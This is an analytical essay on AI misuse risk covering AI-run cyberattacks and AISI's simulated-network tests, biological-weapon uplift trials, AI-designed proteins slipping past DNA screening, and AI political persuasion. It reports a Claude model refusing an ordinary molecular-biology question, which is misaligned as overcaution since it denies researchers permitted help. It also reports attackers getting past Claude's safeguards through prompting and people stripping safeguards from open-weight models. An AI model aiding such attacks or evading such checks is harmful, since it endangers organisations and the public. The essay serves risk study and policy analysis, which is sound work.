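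Accounts differ on how many people carried out the attack. SC Media and Expert Insights describe one hacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group. In both accounts, very few people attacked nine public bodies.

The extent of the theft is also disputed. Nearly all the numbers come from Gambit, which sells security services, and *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) treats the company's account as an allegation. The state of Jalisco, which Gambit listed as a victim, denied that anyone had breached its systems, and the national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved, which supports the claim that somebody misused Claude but doesn't establish how much they took.

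In 2022, before hackers had AI agents, an activist group called Guacamaya took about six terabytes of data from Mexico's defence ministry, forty times as much as was stolen in the 2026 attack. In 2026, AI probably let fewer people attack more agencies in less time. Without it, a single attacker with good tools might still have breached one or two of the nine agencies.

Such attacks may now be much more common. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. One of the victims was the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. Part of the increase may come from victims learning to look for signs of AI. "AI-assisted" could also cover anything from a well-written scam email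 to an attack like the Mexican one.

### Tests on simulated networks

Known attacks are a poor guide to how often agents fail, because failed attacks rarely make the news. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures failure by having models attack a simulated company network. Its best-known network, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers, and a successful attack takes 32 steps. The goal is to steal data from a protected internal database, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

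AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added the later results:

| Model | Complete attacks on The Last Ones |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |

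Ten attempts are too few to show that the later Mythos was twice as reliable. Small improvements at each step also make a large difference to how often an agent finishes a long attack. An agent with a 96% chance of completing each of 32 independent steps would finish 27% of the time, while one with a 98.5% chance would finish 62% of the time. Opus 4.6 never finished the attack but completed 16 steps on average, compared with 22 for the first Mythos.

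AISI also tests models on shorter tasks and estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a human expert needs, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. At the eight-month rate, the length would grow nearly threefold in a year, and at the revised rate nearly sixfold. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

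These doubling times are rough. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time, so the test was too easy to measure its ability properly. Most of the human completion times are experts' estimates. AISI also limited how much text each model could process, and the models would have done better without the limit.

The Last Ones is much easier to attack than a well-defended company. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching, there are few defensive tools, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm.

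### The result of December 2026

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with separate sections for the office, administration and research. It has encrypted internal traffic, a special computer for administrators and software to detect malicious programs. Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI did not plant a way through. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC reviewed the design and did not find a complete route to the goal. AISI expected no public model to solve Zero Energy in 2026.

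On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every completed run of the cybersecurity simulation, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. The time of just over five hours given for GPT-6.2 Astra in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) was for its fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

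Several conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' password protections, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. A badly configured router also let the models reach internal systems without first having to break in. Most importantly, there was no human defender to respond during those 15 hours.

In other ways, the network may have been harder to break into than a real one, because it had no employees to trick into giving up a password and no forgotten old servers. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable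 security team. He thought the newest models could probably breach some British organisations by themselves, which seems reasonable.

Tests on real products support the same conclusion. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular asked models to attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AI laboratories' own agents have also breached real organisations during tests, although nobody intended those attacks.

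### Finding and patching the same flaw

Better models might help either attackers or defenders, because a model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that wrote the software. The company can then publish a patch, which is an update that removes the flaw.

RAND's Burdette and colleagues concluded in 2026 that AI would in time help those who defend networks. In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Caleb Withers argued that AI had so far helped defenders more, but that newer systems could shift the balance towards attackers. These conclusions could both be right if they apply to different periods.

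Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance *f* of finding any one of them, independently of each other. Defenders patch everything they find. An attacker can then use only the flaws that the attacker found and the defenders missed:

$$\text{usable flaws}=100\,f(1-f)$$

For a customer who never installs patches, the attacker can use all 100*f*.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable against a customer who patches | Usable against a customer who never patches |
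|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 |

Equal improvements therefore help attackers at first. Once both sides find more than half the flaws, further improvements help customers who patch but continue to harm those who don't. The real numbers are unknown, and programmers keep adding new flaws. If both sides use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours whichever side searches first.

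Defenders should often have the advantage. A software company has the original code and can search it for flaws before release, when attackers have no product to attack. One patch can then protect millions of customers. Defenders also get many chances to notice an intruder. If a monitoring system has only a 5% independent chance of detecting each step of a 32-step attack, it will detect about four in five attacks before they finish.

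Some evidence suggests that models help with this work. When AISI had several models look for weaknesses in a copy of a live system, every model found something worth patching. But one basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agents' activity, so the chance of noticing each step can be close to zero. The British government is trying out such models in its own defences. *When AI leaves the lab* cautions that a high test score may not carry over to real systems.

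The best argument that AI agents favor attackers is that they could shorten the time it takes to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack. Suppose hackers need 30 days to do this, and a hospital installs patches after 14 days. The hospital is protected 16 days before the attack is ready. If agents cut the hackers' work to one day, the same hospital is exposed for 13 days. Publishing a patch also helps the hackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed.

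AI can also write patches quickly, but a hospital still has to check that a patch won't crash its patient record system. A failed update could stop an operating theatre, so the hospital has more to lose from a mistake than a hacker, who loses little when an attack fails. Haigh advised organisations to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours, which many would find very hard.

Some systems never get patches. The energy industry still runs old equipment that nobody meant to connect to the internet, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Haigh advises taking such systems offline if their owners can't patch or monitor them. The NCSC's head blames years of postponed maintenance, which NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) calls "tech on the cheap". Many of these systems were safe mainly because attacking them was not worth a skilled hacker's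 time, but more of them become worth attacking when an attempt costs $168.

Patching also doesn't stop attackers from using stolen passwords. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways, including phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files) and misuse of valid accounts. Agents can reduce the work needed for both. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly concludes that AI will probably not change what attackers want, but is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

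For now, attackers probably gain more than defenders, and organisations with old systems and few security staff probably lose the most. A large technology company that searches its own code for flaws and watches its network around the clock may become safer.

### Who gets the strongest models

Developers have tried to give defenders a head start by restricting their most capable models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival laboratories and other companies. OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating it uses for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had to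 add stronger protections against misuse before releasing the first Astra model.

Restricting access to models keeps them from some defenders as well as from attackers. A browser maker in the alliance can use Mythos to search its code, and everyone who updates the browser benefits. A small company outside the alliance that writes booking software for clinics can't do the same, and the browser maker's patches won't fix its product.

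Governments also depend on the developers for early access to models. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in mid-November, so British officials had some time to prepare their advice. A government without early access would have learned what the model could do only after its release.

Attackers can also get around restrictions. In both misuse cases, they used commercial models and bypassed the safeguards through prompting. Anthropic could still see the activity and ban the accounts, but nobody can do that when attackers download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed models.

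Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, illustrates how quickly such models catch up and what they still lack. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and later published its weights. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos became the first model to do so, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But it failed all 41 tasks that required turning a flaw into a full working attack, while the leading American models completed 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

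It would be hard to keep cyber ability out of open-weight models altogether. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks this ability increasingly comes from general improvements in programming and in working without help. Developers want those improvements for ordinary customers.

Haigh expects open-weight models to match the ability seen in the Zero Energy test sometime in 2027. If he is right, when AISI published the result, organisations had one to thirteen months to prepare. That may be long enough to replace passwords with something harder to steal, but a power company could need years to replace control equipment that it can't patch.

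## AI help with biological weapons

An AI agent can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself because everything it needs is on a computer. A biological weapon also requires a laboratory, materials and someone to do the physical work. General-purpose models could increase the number of people able to attempt an attack by advising those who know little biology. Biological design tools, which are narrow AI systems trained on proteins or genomes, could increase the damage a skilled team could do by helping it design weapons it could not have designed before.

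Design tools are also harder to control than chatbots because many, like open-weight models, can run on the user's own computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. The survey examined 57 leading tools closely, and 61.5% of those it classified as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

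According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project or released a pathogen on its own. The evidence on AI's contribution therefore comes from tests and experiments.

### From test scores to the laboratory

Chan and colleagues describe two early studies, an OpenAI study of GPT-4 with 100 participants and a RAND exercise in planning attacks. Neither found that AI gave a statistically significant advantage over the internet alone.

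Models have since become much better at answering biology questions. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026 that leading virologists scored 22% on average, while the latest models scored 55–61%.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether this ability helps novices with problems they can solve at a computer. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting as much from the models as they could have. The study was small, with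 57 participants, only ten of whom took the written and multiple-choice tests.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether such help carries over to a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a fully equipped lab. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

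Each participant worked alone on five tasks, ranging from measuring small amounts of liquid to producing a harmless virus. Together the tasks resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on some parts of the work. For example, 68.8% of them kept cells growing, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, although a gap of that size could be chance. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show good technique.

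### How much uplift the trial allows

Too few people finished to conclude much from the comparison of 5.2% with 6.6%. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, it would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not originally planned. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices can do a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28 could do it with AI, but the interval runs from 15 to 52. The trial is therefore compatible with AI somewhat reducing a novice's chances, having no effect, or more than doubling them. The researchers put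 the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%.

This result is still useful evidence against a very large effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, said that several people had lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat because of the result.

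Those lower estimates apply to the models of mid-2025, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND later examined the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models are more accurate. A trial with current models might find much more uplift if bad advice held the novices back, but better advice would help less if the problem was clumsy technique. No one appears to have published such a trial.

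The conditions also differed from those a real attacker would face. The team made the work easier by providing the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks. But participants had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help. It is unclear which differences matter more.

### AI-designed viral genomes

The best-known result from biological design tools involves bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute released a study in which AI generated an entire genome. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* described this as the first time AI had done so successfully. *Science* published the peer-reviewed version, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), in August 2026.

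Genome language models learn patterns in DNA much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Researchers had the models write new versions of the genome of a small, well-studied bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. They then built and tested the designs, and sixteen worked. A mixture of these viruses also stopped the growth of bacteria that had become resistant to viruses, which suggests a possible treatment for infections.

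The study showed that AI can design a complete, working virus, which is much harder than designing one protein. But the virus was one of the simplest known, and the models started from an existing example. According to Chan and colleagues, a later analysis found that the working genomes stayed close to known sequences. A virus dangerous to people would also need to spread between them, make them ill and get past their immune systems. No published study describes a new human pathogen that was designed with AI and shown to work in the laboratory.

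The developers of one of the models, Evo 2, tried to keep it from being useful for such work by leaving viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further. Leaving out the data probably makes misuse harder, but a skilled team with the model on its own computers could undo some of the protection.

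### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A pathogen designed on a computer can't infect anyone until someone makes it, and most laboratories order their DNA from manufacturers. Many manufacturers check each order against a database of dangerous sequences and investigate the customer if they find a match.

Proteins with different sequences can do the same job, so an AI design tool can rewrite a dangerous protein until it no longer resembles anything in the database that DNA screening software checks. A team led by Microsoft worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test whether this could defeat their software (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*). The team used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and thousands got through, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous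 DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

The team and the software providers then wrote patches. GlobalSpec reported that in a second trial the updated software caught 97% of the variants that seemed most dangerous. The work was entirely digital, so nobody knows how many of the variants would actually have been harmful. It showed that the software had a gap and that its makers could close most of it. An attacker who tried one of these variants at random would have a 97% chance of being flagged, so relying on the remaining 3% would be a large risk.

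Better screening software helps only if DNA suppliers use it. Jason Gammack, who runs one such supplier, calls the industry's voluntary rules largely an honour system in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He explains that screening is expensive, so a company that skips it may win the order. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in signing FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which asked legislators to make screening compulsory.

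The White House issued a narrower policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and check every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that a government agency has tested. New machines that make DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that the software has approved. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

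The policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and it leaves out privately funded buyers. It also covers only new machines, so the many already in laboratories remain a risk, as the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall pointed out in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some of its key terms vague.

Screening software also needs to recognise what a sequence does, because AI can change what it looks like. A federal standard was due to require this from 13 October, but less than two weeks earlier the government had still not published the guidance companies needed to follow it, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026). Software can routinely compare sequences, but predicting what a previously unseen protein will do is still a research problem.

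### The developers' own thresholds

AI companies decide in advance what level of biological ability would require stronger safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. Acting on that possibility makes sense because a company that waited for proof would add safeguards only after the danger had arrived. However, the decisions are not evidence that the models had made an attack feasible.

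Evidence from outside the companies supports part of their reasoning. In December 2025 AISI reported that major models could reliably write scientific protocols for making viruses and bacteria from pieces of genetic material. Zhang and colleagues found that AI help greatly improved performance on computer tasks. However, Hong's team tested models with their filters off and still did not confirm that these abilities let novices complete the laboratory work.

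There is less evidence about 2026 models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it told users that the model was more capable and therefore had stronger safeguards. The reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND gives some outside support to the claim that newer models give better biological advice. There is no outside confirmation that this advice makes people more successful in a laboratory, because the only large trial used older models.

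A company's safeguards can inconvenience scientists without keeping the same kind of knowledge from anyone who switches to another model. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models an ordinary question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. Open-weight models answered, and an expert gave the best of them 85%, ten points more than the older Claude Opus 5. The test used one harmless question, so it can't show how the models would handle a dangerous one.

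Safeguards can also fail to block what they should. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used 2025 models, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses.

### Why better answers may not mean more attacks

Biologists call skill learned by doing "tacit knowledge". A cook can follow a bread recipe exactly and still not know when the dough feels right. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that the instructions for most relevant techniques have been public for decades, and that carrying them out is the hard part. If so, a model that finds and explains instructions helps with the easier part.

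In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) disagree. They say that the simplest kind of biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so society should not rely on inexperience for protection. The trial partly supports each side. More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells growing, which the trial team had expected to depend heavily on tacit skill. But more than nine in ten participants in each group failed to complete the core sequence.

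In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera writes that an attacker has to get many steps right in a row. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole attempt succeeds less than 1% of the time. She concludes that AI help with a few steps leaves the overall chance extremely low.

The same arithmetic can also support the opposite conclusion, because gains at different steps multiply. If AI raised the chance of success at each of the seven steps by a factor of 1.42, from 50% to 71%, the whole attempt would succeed about 9% of the time instead of 0.8%, a nearly twelvefold increase. If it helped with only two steps, the chance would rise to 1.6%. The result therefore depends mostly on how many steps AI helps with. In the trial, the estimated uplift for the three core tasks together was about 1.3, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, so there was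 no sign that gains multiply in this way. Real attackers can also repeat a failed step, so their chances are better than the multiplication suggests.

Attackers still need materials and equipment, which AI advice does not supply. A lone attacker would have to find a laboratory and suppliers without attracting attention, whereas an organised group could pool money and skills. Chan and colleagues also worry about insiders, who already have access to a laboratory and can bypass many of the checks. They expect states to gain less in relative terms because states already have experts, though even a small improvement to a large weapons programme could matter.

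Very few people want to carry out a biological attack. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, says the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Those who do want to kill large numbers of people rarely have deep biological expertise. AI could weaken that protection by giving them expertise, but it doesn't give people the motive.

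Finally, somebody may notice. These obstacles can be put into a rough formula. Let *N* be the number of people who try each year, *p* the chance that an attempt would work if nobody interfered, and *d* the chance that somebody stops it first:

$$\text{expected attacks per year}=N\,p\,(1-d)$$

If AI multiplies *p* by 1.42 and nothing else changes, the number of attacks rises by 42%. But if better screening and policing raise *d* from 50% to 65%, the two effects almost exactly cancel. AI could also raise *N* if people who would never have tried come to believe they could succeed. The trial measured only part of *p*, and nobody has a good estimate of *N* or *d*.

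### A small rise in a rare risk

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that there may be many malicious people of ordinary ability, and that if AI gives them an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually use it. Even a much smaller effect could matter because the possible harm is so large. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people is one in 1,000, which is an average of 1,000 deaths a year. If AI multiplied that chance by 1.4, the average would rise by 400, although in most years nobody would die. A government would regard a product that killed 400 people every year as a serious problem.

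Sceptics can reply that the one in 1,000 chance is a guess. If the true chance is one in a million, the same uplift adds less than one death every two years, and the money might save more lives in hospitals. They can also object that the calculation moves directly from success at laboratory tasks to success at mass murder. Precautions have drawbacks too, since a filter that blocks ordinary biology questions slows down researchers who use AI to develop vaccines and treatments.

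Biological attacks are too rare for experience to show soon whether AI makes them more likely. If attacks went from one every 1,000 years to one every 700, nobody could detect the change within a lifetime. Even after an outbreak, it might be unclear whether AI had played any part. The best available evidence would come from more laboratory trials, including trials with people who already have some training. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, according to a METR author who proposed running one about every six months.

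The argument for precaution is strongest for measures that are cheap and useful even if AI adds little to the risk. DNA screening would make sense without AI, because people could order dangerous sequences before chatbots existed. Gronvall also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks. Britain is trying to strengthen its defences with AI. Late in 2026 it set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and prevent misuse, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

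Withholding biological help from everyone is harder to justify. Refusals slow legitimate researchers, while a determined attacker may be able to use an open-weight model instead. Verifying users and giving scientists who pass the check fuller access would probably hinder less research while providing the same protection. It would not stop an insider, who would also pass.

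## Political persuasion and surveillance

Weak AI could change who holds political power through ordinary use, because every politician wants support and many governments want to know who opposes them, whereas very few people want to build a biological weapon. AI might change what people believe, or let a state watch what they do with fewer police officers.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

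Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models against people who persuade professionally or competitively. Their four experiments, first published in June 2026, covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In three of the experiments, people in an online survey rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal. They then exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or a model. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

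The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because the best performer in each expert group won £1,000. One group was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a persuasion tournament. Another was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and got about eight paid hours to prepare. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

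| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

A shift of 13 points means that average agreement rose from, say, 45 to 58, not that 13% of people changed sides. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

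The coached debaters had spent eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by only about one point, which could be chance. Restricting the AI narrowed the gap more. It normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI had to write at roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

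This suggests that AI is more persuasive than people mainly because it says more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. The experiment's rules may have exaggerated its advantage, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, as real campaigners can.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for years. But people may be much more willing to give away 21 pence than to change their vote.

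Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers detected no lasting effect on donations.

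### What makes a model persuasive

Having the largest model may give the richest companies and governments only a small advantage in persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how persuasive 19 models were on 707 political issues, with 76,977 people in Britain. They estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

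Telling models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the listener, which many people fear, added less than one point.

The team also found a cheap way to make a small open-weight model more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the small model wrote at least 12 replies and the second model picked the most promising one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a leading commercial model from August 2024. A small party or a fraudster could probably afford this method, and a commercial developer's refusal to help would not stop them.

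More persuasive models were often less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its false claims were probably not what made it persuasive, because telling another model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. Accuracy seems to fall because models that make many claims run out of good ones.

In the 2026 experiments, people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their conversation partner had made things up, so accuracy depends largely on whoever builds and instructs the model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could gain power even if every campaign has equal access to the models, because developers decide which positions their models will argue for.

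### From a survey to an election

The researchers paid the participants in these experiments to have a conversation, but a campaign has to find people who will talk to it without being paid. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a group aligned with the Democrats hired the company Convos to text more than a million voters. According to Deseret News (2026), this led to just over 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks, or about one for every 100 voters texted.

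If one in ten of those conversations changed a vote, which would be a very large effect, the campaign would have gained about 1,000 votes from a million voters, enough to decide only an extremely close race. The real number was probably lower, since people who reply to a campaign may already support it, and some of those it persuades will change their minds again before election day.

About 20 full-time staff could also have held all 10,000 conversations in three weeks, if each had lasted 14 minutes. Using AI saved the group the staff's wages, which matters more to a poor campaign than to a rich one. That saving would matter far more if a million people wanted to talk.

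As more campaigns use such tools, voters' attention may become even harder to get. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that many voters already ignore political texts and that Apple's phones can filter them out of the main inbox. Rival campaigns can buy the same software, and if a voter spends ten minutes with each side's chatbot, the two effects may largely cancel out. The experiments tested one side at a time, so they did not measure this.

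Even so, campaign spending on AI has grown enormously. In October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026). The total for the 2024 elections was $50,000. But campaigns would probably have spent much of the $137 million on advertising even without AI. Advertisements also can't answer questions, and in the 2025 experiments a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

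The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) describes most campaign uses of AI as a continuation of decades of computerisation. One progressive group claimed that AI cut the time it spent drafting fundraising messages by a third in 2024, which is useful but hardly a new kind of power.

Chatbots that voters choose to consult may matter more, because they don't have to compete for attention. In a survey, two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to look for election information, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. These chatbots aren't instructed to win votes for anyone, but they make mistakes.

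NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven major chatbots in October. About 14% of the answers on how to vote were wrong or out of date, and about 6% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of these questions. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because the researchers had used its programming interface, but the researchers said they got comparable results from Claude's ordinary website.

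Another test, which AFP describes, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers about the election. In the test NPR covered, only 5% of answers contained a clear factual error. The two teams probably asked different questions and used different standards for what counted as an error.

A wrong deadline can keep someone from voting, but it doesn't obviously help one party, while a deliberate falsehood is more likely to. In late October, Google's and Microsoft's tools repeated a false allegation against a Senate candidate that looked like Russian disinformation. When AFP tried again after fact-checkers had debunked the story, the tools cited the fact-checkers. If a lie appears the day before a vote, fact-checkers might not have time to debunk it before people rely on the tools' answers.

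The overall effect also depends on what voters would have read instead. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to AI increased people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. On this evidence, AI persuades very well in private conversations, but there is no sign yet that it has decided a major election. The surveys and error counts from 2026 don't measure changed votes, so they can't rule out that possibility.

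### Facial recognition in China

Surveillance doesn't require anyone's attention or consent. The strongest evidence that surveillance strengthens a government comes from China between 2013 and 2020, before modern language models. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined records of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats with a database of nearly three million government contracts. They also identified 7,837 Chinese companies that made facial-recognition AI. One contract was a city police force's order for a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

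The team first found that unrest led local police and other security agencies to buy more facial recognition. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to it.

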